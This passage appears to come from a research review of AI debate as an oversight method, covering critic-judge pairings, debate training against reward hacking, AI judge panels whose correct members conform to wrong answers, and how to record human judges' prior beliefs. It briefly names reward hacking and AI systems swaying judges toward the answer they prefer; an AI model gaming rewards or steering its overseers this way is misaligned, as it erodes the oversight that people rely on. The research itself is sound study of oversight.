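*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. Debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

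Elasky and colleagues also report both kinds of error. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. (Accepting a wrong solution is called a false positive in the paper but a false negative here.) Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

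More rounds may help when debate is part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge that saw an answer, a critique and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that saw only the answer and critique. But these problems had checkable solutions. On a political question, a critic that shares the judge's lean doesn't help, however capable it is.

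### Choosing judges and recording what they believed

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that who judges a debate matters at least as much as whether there is one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. After debate, groups in which most members started with the right general belief reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most started with the wrong one. On a contested question, nobody can pick a group with the right belief in advance without taking a side, so the safest course is to have judges from both sides assess every debate.

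A panel of AI judges is a weaker safeguard because, as described earlier, the judges' errors overlap. Discussion can make things worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, though that difference could be due to chance.

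Researchers should record each judge's general belief, specific answer and confidence before showing any arguments. Otherwise they can't tell whether the debate persuaded a judge or the judge already agreed. They should also record these before the judge learns which answer the AI system prefers, because that knowledge strongly swayed people in Recchia and colleagues' studies. Writing down an answer might make some people cling to it, so researchers may want to have a few judges skip that step for comparison.

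The results then need to be sorted by the judge's side and by the side the correct answer supports. With two sides, this gives four groups, each with its own error rates before and after the debate. If judges on side A improve only when the correct answer supports side A, debate has strengthened their lean, even if their average accuracy has risen. Developers who plan to train a model on the verdicts have the most reason to check this, because training can magnify any remaining lean.
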